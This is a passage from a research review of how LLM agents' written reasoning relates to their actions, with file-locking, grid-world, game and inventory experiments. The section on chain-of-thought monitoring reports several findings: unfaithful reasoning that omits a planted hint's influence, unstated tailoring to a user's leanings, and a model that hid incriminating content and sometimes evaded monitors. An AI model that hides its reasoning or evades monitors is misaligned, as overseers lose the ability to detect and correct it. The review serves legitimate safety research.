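Mouseli and Moayedi applied several of these tests to an agent whose environment changes while it acts. The agent manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The first observation lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent has to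 work that out from the history, which stays in its prompt throughout.

The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, because both can run with or without written reasoning. They measured the violation rate, which is the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a log file or the report that targeted a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

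The range for each model covers three versions of the reasoning agent, which differ in how much of their earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. Comparing them separates the effect of reasoning before a command from the effect of having earlier reasoning to reread. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the software deleted all earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Keeping it helped more in episodes twice as long, where it reduced the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

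Notes also helped an agent that did not reason at the current step. With all the earlier reasoning in its prompt, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 1.25 times per 100 decisions instead of 5.25, partly because it tried to move fewer files. But notes go out of date, and in one test outdated notes were worse than none. The researchers took 75 moments at which the agent's last note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, then announced that the file's lock had flipped. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with the notes and in 10 without them.

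Fresh reasoning made the agent much more responsive to the announcement, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had also flipped earlier in the history. In a new set of runs, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13, which suggests that the model had been confusing one announcement with another.

### What the reasoning has to contain

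To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and changed only the text just before the command. These prompts came from later in the episodes, so the rates can't be compared with the earlier rates.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
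| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

The dots did not help, so the benefit does not come from extra tokens alone. The table of locks gave the agent the facts it was supposed to work out, yet the agent often moved files that the table listed as locked. It also attempted many more moves, so the total number of violations did not fall. The model's own reasoning must do something besides establishing which files are locked, and the researchers suggest that it connects those facts to what the rules allow.

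They then swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file and moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. When the researchers combined the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the history, the model's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

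Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the agent seems to follow the text's conclusions and plan more than its individual statements of fact. When the file's lock had also flipped since the start, swapping still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

These swaps show that the reasoning can control the action, though they use text that the model did not write for that situation. They also show that anything that corrupts the reasoning can lead the agent to break a rule.

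### Asking the agent instead

An observer can try to learn what a non-reasoning agent believes by asking it. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether each file was currently locked and compared the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked". They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

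Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when a file's lock state had not changed since the history last stated it, but only 0.28 when the lock had since flipped and the stated value was outdated. The second score is so far below chance that the answers must have favoured the old value. Letting the model reason first raised that score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning.

However, outdated beliefs explain few of the rule violations. Qwen3-8B moved or deleted a locked log file 112 times when acting without reasoning. In 106 of those cases, the file was last described in the history as locked and had not changed since. The model's answers are almost always right in such cases.

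Activation patching suggests why a model's answer can be a poor guide to its action. The researchers ended the same history with either the question about the lock or the cue for a command. They then replaced activations at one layer and one group of tokens with those from a history in which the file was locked. In the middle layers, the answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question. The command depended more on the earlier history, where patching recovered up to 0.57 of the difference between the two histories for Qwen3-8B and up to 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B. The question apparently makes the model retrieve whether the file is locked in a way that it may not when it simply acts.

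The environment is small and both models come from one developer, but the experiments give unusually direct evidence that an agent's actions can depend on its reasoning.

### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

In other experiments, models had an answer before they wrote anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

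Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning with a deliberate mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. A model can therefore have an answer early and still change it in response to the written reasoning.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction while they wrote. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning changed too. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. Someone who read only the first kind of text would see a coherent argument and no sign of steering. Cox and colleagues also steered at the answer's own tokens, so some of the effect may have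 bypassed the reasoning. In a model trained specifically to reason, they could sometimes decode the answer in advance but could rarely change it by steering.

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from part of its reasoning: a probe, a forced answer, and a separate language model that read the text so far and reported whether the text indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the model that read the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

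On a recall question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On another question, about printing part of a list in Python, the probe at first favoured the answer that was correct for an older version. The probe switched answers 38 steps in, when the model identified the version in the question as Python 3.

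At least some expressions of doubt reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking appeared about once every 50 steps in these responses, compared with once every 22 steps in the others. But these remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's reading, so an observer can't use a written "wait" to tell exactly when the model changed its mind.

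Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. They defined the boundary as the sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence. If confidence after four successive sentences were 0.20, 0.25, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary would be the third sentence. The jump was typically sharp. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems, it was 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

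The text after the boundary often contained rechecking and hedging, but it hardly affected the forced answer. Before the boundary, some of GPT-OSS-20B's forced answers were confident guesses that it later dropped, so the early reasoning was not just for show. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also removed the later text, where the model might have corrected the errors.

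None of these problems required an agent to act, and one final answer to a mathematics problem is easier to track than a series of actions. However, researchers have also located commitment points for an agent's moves in a grid world.

### Which tasks make the reasoning matter

These results differ largely according to whether the model can reach an answer without writing. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by putting an error into one step of a correct solution and making the model continue from there. Gemma 2 followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy fell across the same three sets, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

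Whether the model follows an error seems to depend on whether it already has a strong answer of its own. The type of error was not the main cause, since changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic but 3.9% on school mathematics. The number of steps a problem needs doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Within the general knowledge questions, the model followed the error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a subject called global facts.

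When a model doesn't follow an error in its written reasoning, the reasoning may still affect its answer, because the model may have detected and corrected the error. Jia and Mu used a language model to try to distinguish correcting an error from ignoring it. Among continuations that still reached the right answer, the share classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the classifying model. A model trained to reason followed fewer errors overall, which may reflect better checking.

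Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the boundary more than task difficulty did, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results. But Scalena's team excluded every problem the model could solve without reasoning, and those are the problems where one would expect the earliest commitment.

The file-locking task is consistent with this, because the agent has to combine several announcements and apply a rule to the result, which the models do badly in a single pass. In a longer job, the same agent might need its reasoning to decide which file is safe to move but not to decide to list a directory. An observer therefore has to test the reasoning at the step in question.

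### The case for monitoring, and what the text leaves out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers a valuable chance to spot an intention to misbehave. It recommends monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. The case for monitoring is strongest when the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, because it then has less room to omit important steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found reasoning more faithful in such cases.

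The main evidence against relying on written reasoning comes from tests with planted hints. In the *CRoS* (2026) version, researchers pick questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint towards a wrong answer. They then take the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which the rate was as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports unfaithful reasoning without planted hints.

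Agents also pick up information from emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's own leanings. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as an email chain. The researchers then checked whether the answer matched the user's leanings and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. Their measure of omission is:

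unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the model states this in its reasoning for 60% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Unstated adoption was higher in every model when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Some answers may match the preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but they could not rule it out.

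They also asked a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers from eight of the models. Given the question, the evidence and the answer, it did moderately well. Adding the models' reasoning raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Instructing the models to credit their sources narrowed the gap in omissions between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those largely by making omissions more common for messages.

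These omissions concern what led to a decision, but an agent may still need its reasoning to carry the decision out. It might work through the locks step by step in writing and never mention the email that made it want to move a particular file.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' inability to shape their reasoning on request as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, included less incriminating information in it, and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release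 tests.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to models' ability to solve problems without writing and their ability to control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. If so, a larger model may not need to write to act safely in tasks like the file-locking one, where a model of 8 billion parameters does.

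Training may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models where monitoring had become harder, for example because earlier training had compressed the reasoning or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Text can predict an output without having produced it, so the reward alone does not guarantee that the model uses what it writes. But in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

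## When an agent has the right information and still acts wrongly

The file-locking agent sometimes moved a file that a correct table in its prompt listed as locked. A bad action like this can have three causes. The agent may have a wrong belief, for example because it overlooked the entry in the table. It may have an unwanted preference, such as caring more about clearing the folder than about obeying the rule. Or it may have the right belief and preferences but fail to turn them into the right action. The log looks the same in all three cases, but clearer information about the locks would help only if the agent had a wrong belief.

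### Splitting up the loss

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to state one and 0.3 to state two. Going left is worth 1 in state one, going right is worth 1 in state two, and each is worth nothing in the other state. The agent goes right.

Regret is the value an action loses compared with the best action in the same state. Going right has a regret of 1 in state one and 0 in state two, so its expected regret under the agent's belief is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

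The agent could have avoided only part of this loss. Under its belief, going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3, so it lost 0.4 by going right. This avoidable part is the belief-action gap. The other 0.3, called the value of knowing the true state, comes from uncertainty, because an agent that knew the state would always get 1 instead of an expected 0.7 at best.

With v(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, and E for the average over the agent's belief:

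expected regret = E[maxₐ′ v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

belief-action gap = maxₐ′ E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

value of knowing the state = E[maxₐ′ v(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[v(s, a′)]

Expected regret is always the sum of the gap and the regret due to uncertainty. If the agent had gone left, its gap would have been 0 and its expected regret 0.3, all of it due to uncertainty. The gap also doesn't depend on luck. If the world is in state two, going right turns out well, but the gap is still 0.4.

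The gap depends on what the agent wants. If going right were worth 3 to the agent in state two, going right would have an expected value of 0.9 and be the best choice. A researcher who assumed it was worth only 1 would then report a gap of 0.4, even though the agent had followed its own preferences. To measure the gap, researchers therefore need good estimates of both the agent's beliefs and its values.

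### A grid-world agent before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues estimated both for GPT-OSS-20B in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid, which it saw in full at every step. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the answer it gave when forced to respond straight after the prompt.

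Probes supplied the beliefs about the agent's position, the key and the door. To estimate the values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the preferences that would explain them. They gave each state a value g, a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state, and assumed that

P(move) ∝ exp(g(state the move leads to))

They then chose the weights that made the observed moves as probable as possible. These are the averages over all decisions:

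| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief (higher means less certain) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its decoded belief more closely, even though that belief had become less certain. The same changes appeared in 762 decisions from states absent from the probes' training data. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

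Part of the change may instead come from the estimators. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. On new states, the values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves, and those fitted after predicted 45.2%. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. Since the values are supposed to explain the moves, a poor fit makes the moves look inconsistent. The gap before reasoning may therefore be large partly because the researchers had a worse estimate of what the agent wanted.

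The position probe was also less accurate after reasoning. The share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, and the share at most one square off fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. A less certain belief can shrink the gap even if the agent acts the same way. In the two-state example, suppose the belief weakens from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent still goes right. Expected regret falls from 0.7 to 0.55, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the value of knowing the state rises from 0.3 to 0.45. All three move in the same direction as in the table. The agent's belief may not have become less certain, since the grid is still in its prompt and the probe may just work less well on the later activations.

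The researchers repeated the analysis on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct both times, and the gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But the decoded belief became less certain in these cases too, so this check doesn't rule out the effect of blurring.

A separate experiment in a four-room grid gives better evidence that the activations contained what the agent needed. When the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best moves instead of the agent's own, its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. A simple readout could therefore identify the best moves much more accurately than it could predict the agent's moves. In three other cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when the researchers asked, that the way was blocked. Three cases are few, and the question itself may have prompted the model to check, as it seemed to in the file-locking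 task.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) supports the idea that reasoning narrows such gaps, using a measure with no fitted values. It tested models on tasks that always required an external tool. The measure is the share of cases in which a model correctly judged that it needed the tool but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. A difference near zero could also mean that the two kinds of mismatch are equally common, but the paper attributes the reduction mainly to models acting on judgments that were already correct.

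### When the agent makes up its mind

Okcu and colleagues studied how an agent settles on a move by forcing it to answer at up to 80 points in its reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, with about 520 tokens left.

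In 753 decisions, the agent also wrote a sentence that clearly settled on its final move. The forced answers had almost always settled on that move earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. An observer who waits for the agent to announce its choice will therefore usually learn of it late. However, researchers can identify a commitment point only after the reasoning has ended. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had a 9% chance of changing again.

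The content of the reasoning also changed once the agent committed to a move. Sentences describing the grid fell from 68% of the reasoning to 29%, while sentences working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. A language model assigned these labels with moderate accuracy. The labels don't show whether the later sentences check the chosen move or merely justify it.

If better beliefs caused the agent to settle, its answers about the grid should improve at about the same time. The researchers asked the agent six questions after successive sentences: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Its accuracy was 82.8% before it settled and 83.0% afterwards. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed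 correct.

So when the agent changed its mind, it was rarely because it had corrected one of these six facts. But choosing a move in a maze also depends on the route to the key or the goal, which none of the questions covered. The agent could have discovered that a corridor was a dead end without changing any of its answers.

The answers still helped to predict mistakes. The researchers tried to forecast whether the agent would abandon a best move within the next three sentences. Forecasts based on the agent's progress and current preferences had an average precision of 0.273, compared with 0.066 for random ranking. Adding the model's answers and its uncertainty about them raised the forecasts' average precision to 0.334.

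### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues next tested whether the prompt or the reasoning has more influence on the move. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Swapping the reasoning also redirected the agent in the file-locking experiments.

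The researchers could produce the same effect by adding a single sentence claiming that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its original move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

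Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a nonlinear probe could read how settled the model's choice was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens in one layer with those from another decision redirected the move in at most 20.8% of cases.

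This contrast doesn't show that the decision is in the text rather than the activations. The added sentence specifies which move to make, and every later layer can process it, whereas the steering changed only a few tokens at one layer. Arghal and colleagues had also failed to change any moves by editing a single layer in a similar grid. The probe measured how firmly the model preferred a move, not which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues had no direction already known to control this model's moves, so they can't say whether a better edit would have worked.

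### Games with known payoffs

The weakest part of the grid-world analysis is the estimate of what the agent wants. Sobotka and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using strategy games whose rules set how many points each outcome is worth. They distinguish an observation-belief gap, where the agent fails to work out a hidden fact from what it has seen, from a belief-action gap, where it fails to act on what it has worked out.

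They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B on three games. In the first, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the model must infer the opponent's habits. The second is a simplified three-player poker with 20 cards. The third is The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word while one of them, who doesn't know it, tries to blend in.

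The link from observation to belief weakened as inference required more steps. The researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types. When the types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the two larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type had separate habits for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's limitations could not fully explain it.

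The models also reacted less to new evidence as a game went on. Early in the repeated game, Llama 3.1's decoded beliefs changed by about as much as probability theory requires, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn.

Suppose that in a game, playing A scores 4 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while playing B scores 8 and 4. A model that believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.7 should play B, because its expected score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5 points for A and 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 for B. If it plays A instead, it loses 1.3 points on average, even if its belief is accurate.

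Sobotka and colleagues made this comparison in 1,000 repeated games. In about 95% of them, acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it compares the best action with the model's mixture of actions, so a model that plays the better action 90% of the time still counts as losing. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 earned only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of the rest. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only the model's most probable action.

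Part of the loss came from a bias toward the letter A that was unrelated to the opponent. When A was the best action, Llama 3.1 often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, its probabilities were lower and varied widely. The bias toward A remained even when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but it did not consistently increase their payoffs across the three games.

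The models may not act on the decoded belief. In a harder version of the opponent test, the models had to infer each type's habits from its payoffs. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama 3.1 chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first identifying the type. The belief-action gap therefore shows that the activations contain enough information for better play, but not that the model accessed this information and then failed to use it.

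More capable models have a smaller gap between belief and action. In the two-action game, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by acting on its own stated belief in 8.5% of trials. With three actions, this rose to 28.1%. Letting models write before they answered also helped. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then showed little of the letter bias.

### Correct diagnoses in a longer job

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) looks for the same split in a simulated job. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Hidden problems can arise with demand, suppliers, freight prices, ports, product quality and a shipping canal. The agent reads noisy weekly reports, places an order and writes down its reasons. A separate language model checks whether those reasons name the real problems.

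To judge the costs fairly, Deb and Krishnan built a reference program that sees only the reports the agent sees. It updates an exact belief about each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest option. They also ran a simple rule that tops up the stock and ignores all warning signs. An agent's skill is:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

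In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26.

Across 50 simulated histories, the four models tested in July 2026 named 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. Their average skill varied much more: 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last two did worse than the rule that ignored every warning.

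The models sometimes did too little about a problem they had noticed, and sometimes too much. In 63% of the histories with quality problems, GPT-5.4 mentioned the problems but never paid for an inspection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but then locked in its freight rates for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered far more than it could sell.

Deb and Krishnan attribute most of the failures to control, meaning the choice of action. But an agent can identify a problem and still be wrong about its effects. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that a port was congested, then stopped ordering because it had 104 units in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. It apparently misjudged when the stock would arrive, which could just as well count as a failure of belief. The reference program also knows the exact odds of each problem starting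 and ending, while the models get only a description in words, so some of the difference in cost may come from the models' poorer forecasts.

### Observations that fail to change a belief

The household agent that overlooked a knife on the table failed at an earlier point, because it never updated its belief to match the information in its prompt. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Their yes-or-no questions seem to have measured beliefs the agents used, since the answers matched the agents' next written thoughts in 92–96% of the cases they checked.

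The agents might have missed the new observation in a long prompt, so the researchers cut the history in their 100 cases to the last two turns. The inertia persisted in 95% of the cases. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the prompt, the agents' answers became correct on average and the agents completed more tasks, so a wrong belief was at least part of the problem.

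An observer's correct description isn't available in ordinary use, so Wang and colleagues had each agent write what it expected to happen, how this compared with the observation, and an updated summary of its surroundings before each action. They call this Estimate-Verify-Update. The summary replaces most of the history, which reduced the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893 in one comparison. When they repeated their questions after each part, the agents' belief became correct during the comparison and much firmer after the update. This is partly expected, because by then the agents had written the correct fact themselves.

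The method had a success rate of 49.8% on household tasks, compared with 46.3% for asking the agent to reflect several times, and used slightly fewer reasoning tokens. On unfamiliar science tasks, it beat a method that only summarizes the history, 70.8% to 64.9%. However, the agent writes its "expectation" when the new observation is already in its prompt, so an observer can't treat this text as a record of what the agent expected before seeing the observation.

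Training can make inertia worse. Zou and colleagues trained a model to diagnose patients by asking questions, and rewarded it only for the final answer. Its accuracy improved, but a measure of how closely it stuck to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Replacing every patient's reply with "Unknown" lowered its score by 10.75 points before training and 5.5 points afterwards, so the trained model relied less on the replies.

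They explain this as a trap. If the agent doesn't use the answers it gets, good questions earn no more reward than bad ones, so training doesn't encourage them. And if it asks few good questions, it gets little practice at using the answers. Their fix, AREW, gives each step its own credit. A step counts as good if a question brought out new information or the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose, and as bad if the question brought out nothing new or that confidence fell. Training then shifts credit from bad steps to good ones within the run, without changing the final reward.

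These are some of the success rates with and without the two repairs:

| Repair | Model and task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-Verify-Update, by prompting | DeepSeek V3.2, unfamiliar household tasks | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| Estimate-Verify-Update, by training | Qwen2.5-3B, unfamiliar household tasks | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Estimate-Verify-Update, by training | Qwen2.5-3B, unfamiliar science tasks | 52.8% | 70.8% |
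| AREW | Qwen2.5-7B, medical diagnosis | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| AREW | Qwen2.5-7B, inferring a user's preferences | 18.3% | 80.3% |
| AREW | Qwen2.5-7B, easier troubleshooting | 37.3% | 41.0% |

Writing out beliefs produced an average gain of 10.4 percentage points when the researchers trained models to do it and 3.3 points when they only prompted them. However, the trained models were also much smaller.

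AREW's largest gain was on the preference task, where the success rate rose from 18.3% under ordinary training to 80.3%. Zou and colleagues tested the method's tolerance for errors by randomly reversing some of the good and bad labels. The success rate fell to 40.0% with a tenth of the labels reversed, but was 65.0% with a fifth reversed. With half reversed, the labels carry no information, yet the model still reached 30.3%. These results make the gain less certain, because they suggest that training runs vary a lot and that some of the improvement may not depend on the labels being right.

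## Whether the readings help predict and explain behaviour

A diagnosis such as "the agent never updated its belief" is useful if it helps an observer predict how the agent would act if a stated condition changed. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability, and it applies to explanations of any kind. In the key example, a good explanation of why the agent entered the left room should let us predict whether it would still do so if both sensor readings were switched.

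A reading can be accurate without helping to predict or explain behaviour. In the T-maze, agent A went where the floor pointed, wherever the pill was. A probe could probably still have decoded the pill's location from the agent's activations, because in its usual mazes the floor indicates that location. An observer who accurately read "the pill is on the left" and saw the agent go left would have wrongly concluded that it went left because the pill was there. Other readings don't help because they repeat what the observer already knows from the log. To catch both problems, researchers compare the predictions of observers who have the reading with those of observers who don't.

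### Heat maps of a game screen

Researchers who study game-playing agents met this problem early, with saliency maps. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made them for Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Their program blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and measures how far its outputs move. With f for the outputs:

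saliency of a patch ∝ ‖f(original screen) − f(screen with the patch blurred)‖²

Suppose the network gives "left" a score of 2.0 and "right" a score of 1.0. If blurring the ball changes these to 1.4 and 1.3, the squared distance is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. If blurring a corner of the screen lowers only the "left" score, to 1.9, the squared distance is 0.01. The program repeats this across the screen and draws the results over the game, usually in blue for effects on the agent's choice and red for effects on its estimate of future reward.

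In Breakout, an agent can make a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball up through it to the top rows. A saliency map may light up at the tunnel, but that doesn't establish that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested that explanation with a version of the game that let them set the position of every object. If the agent aimed at tunnels, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. But it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the patch. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

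The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the brightness of the score stayed almost the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted from the map which change would do the most harm.

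Enemies also seemed to light up as they approached the player, but over 1,000 frames their brightness was at best weakly related to their distance. Moving enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness. The researchers could have rejected the explanation from the correlation alone.

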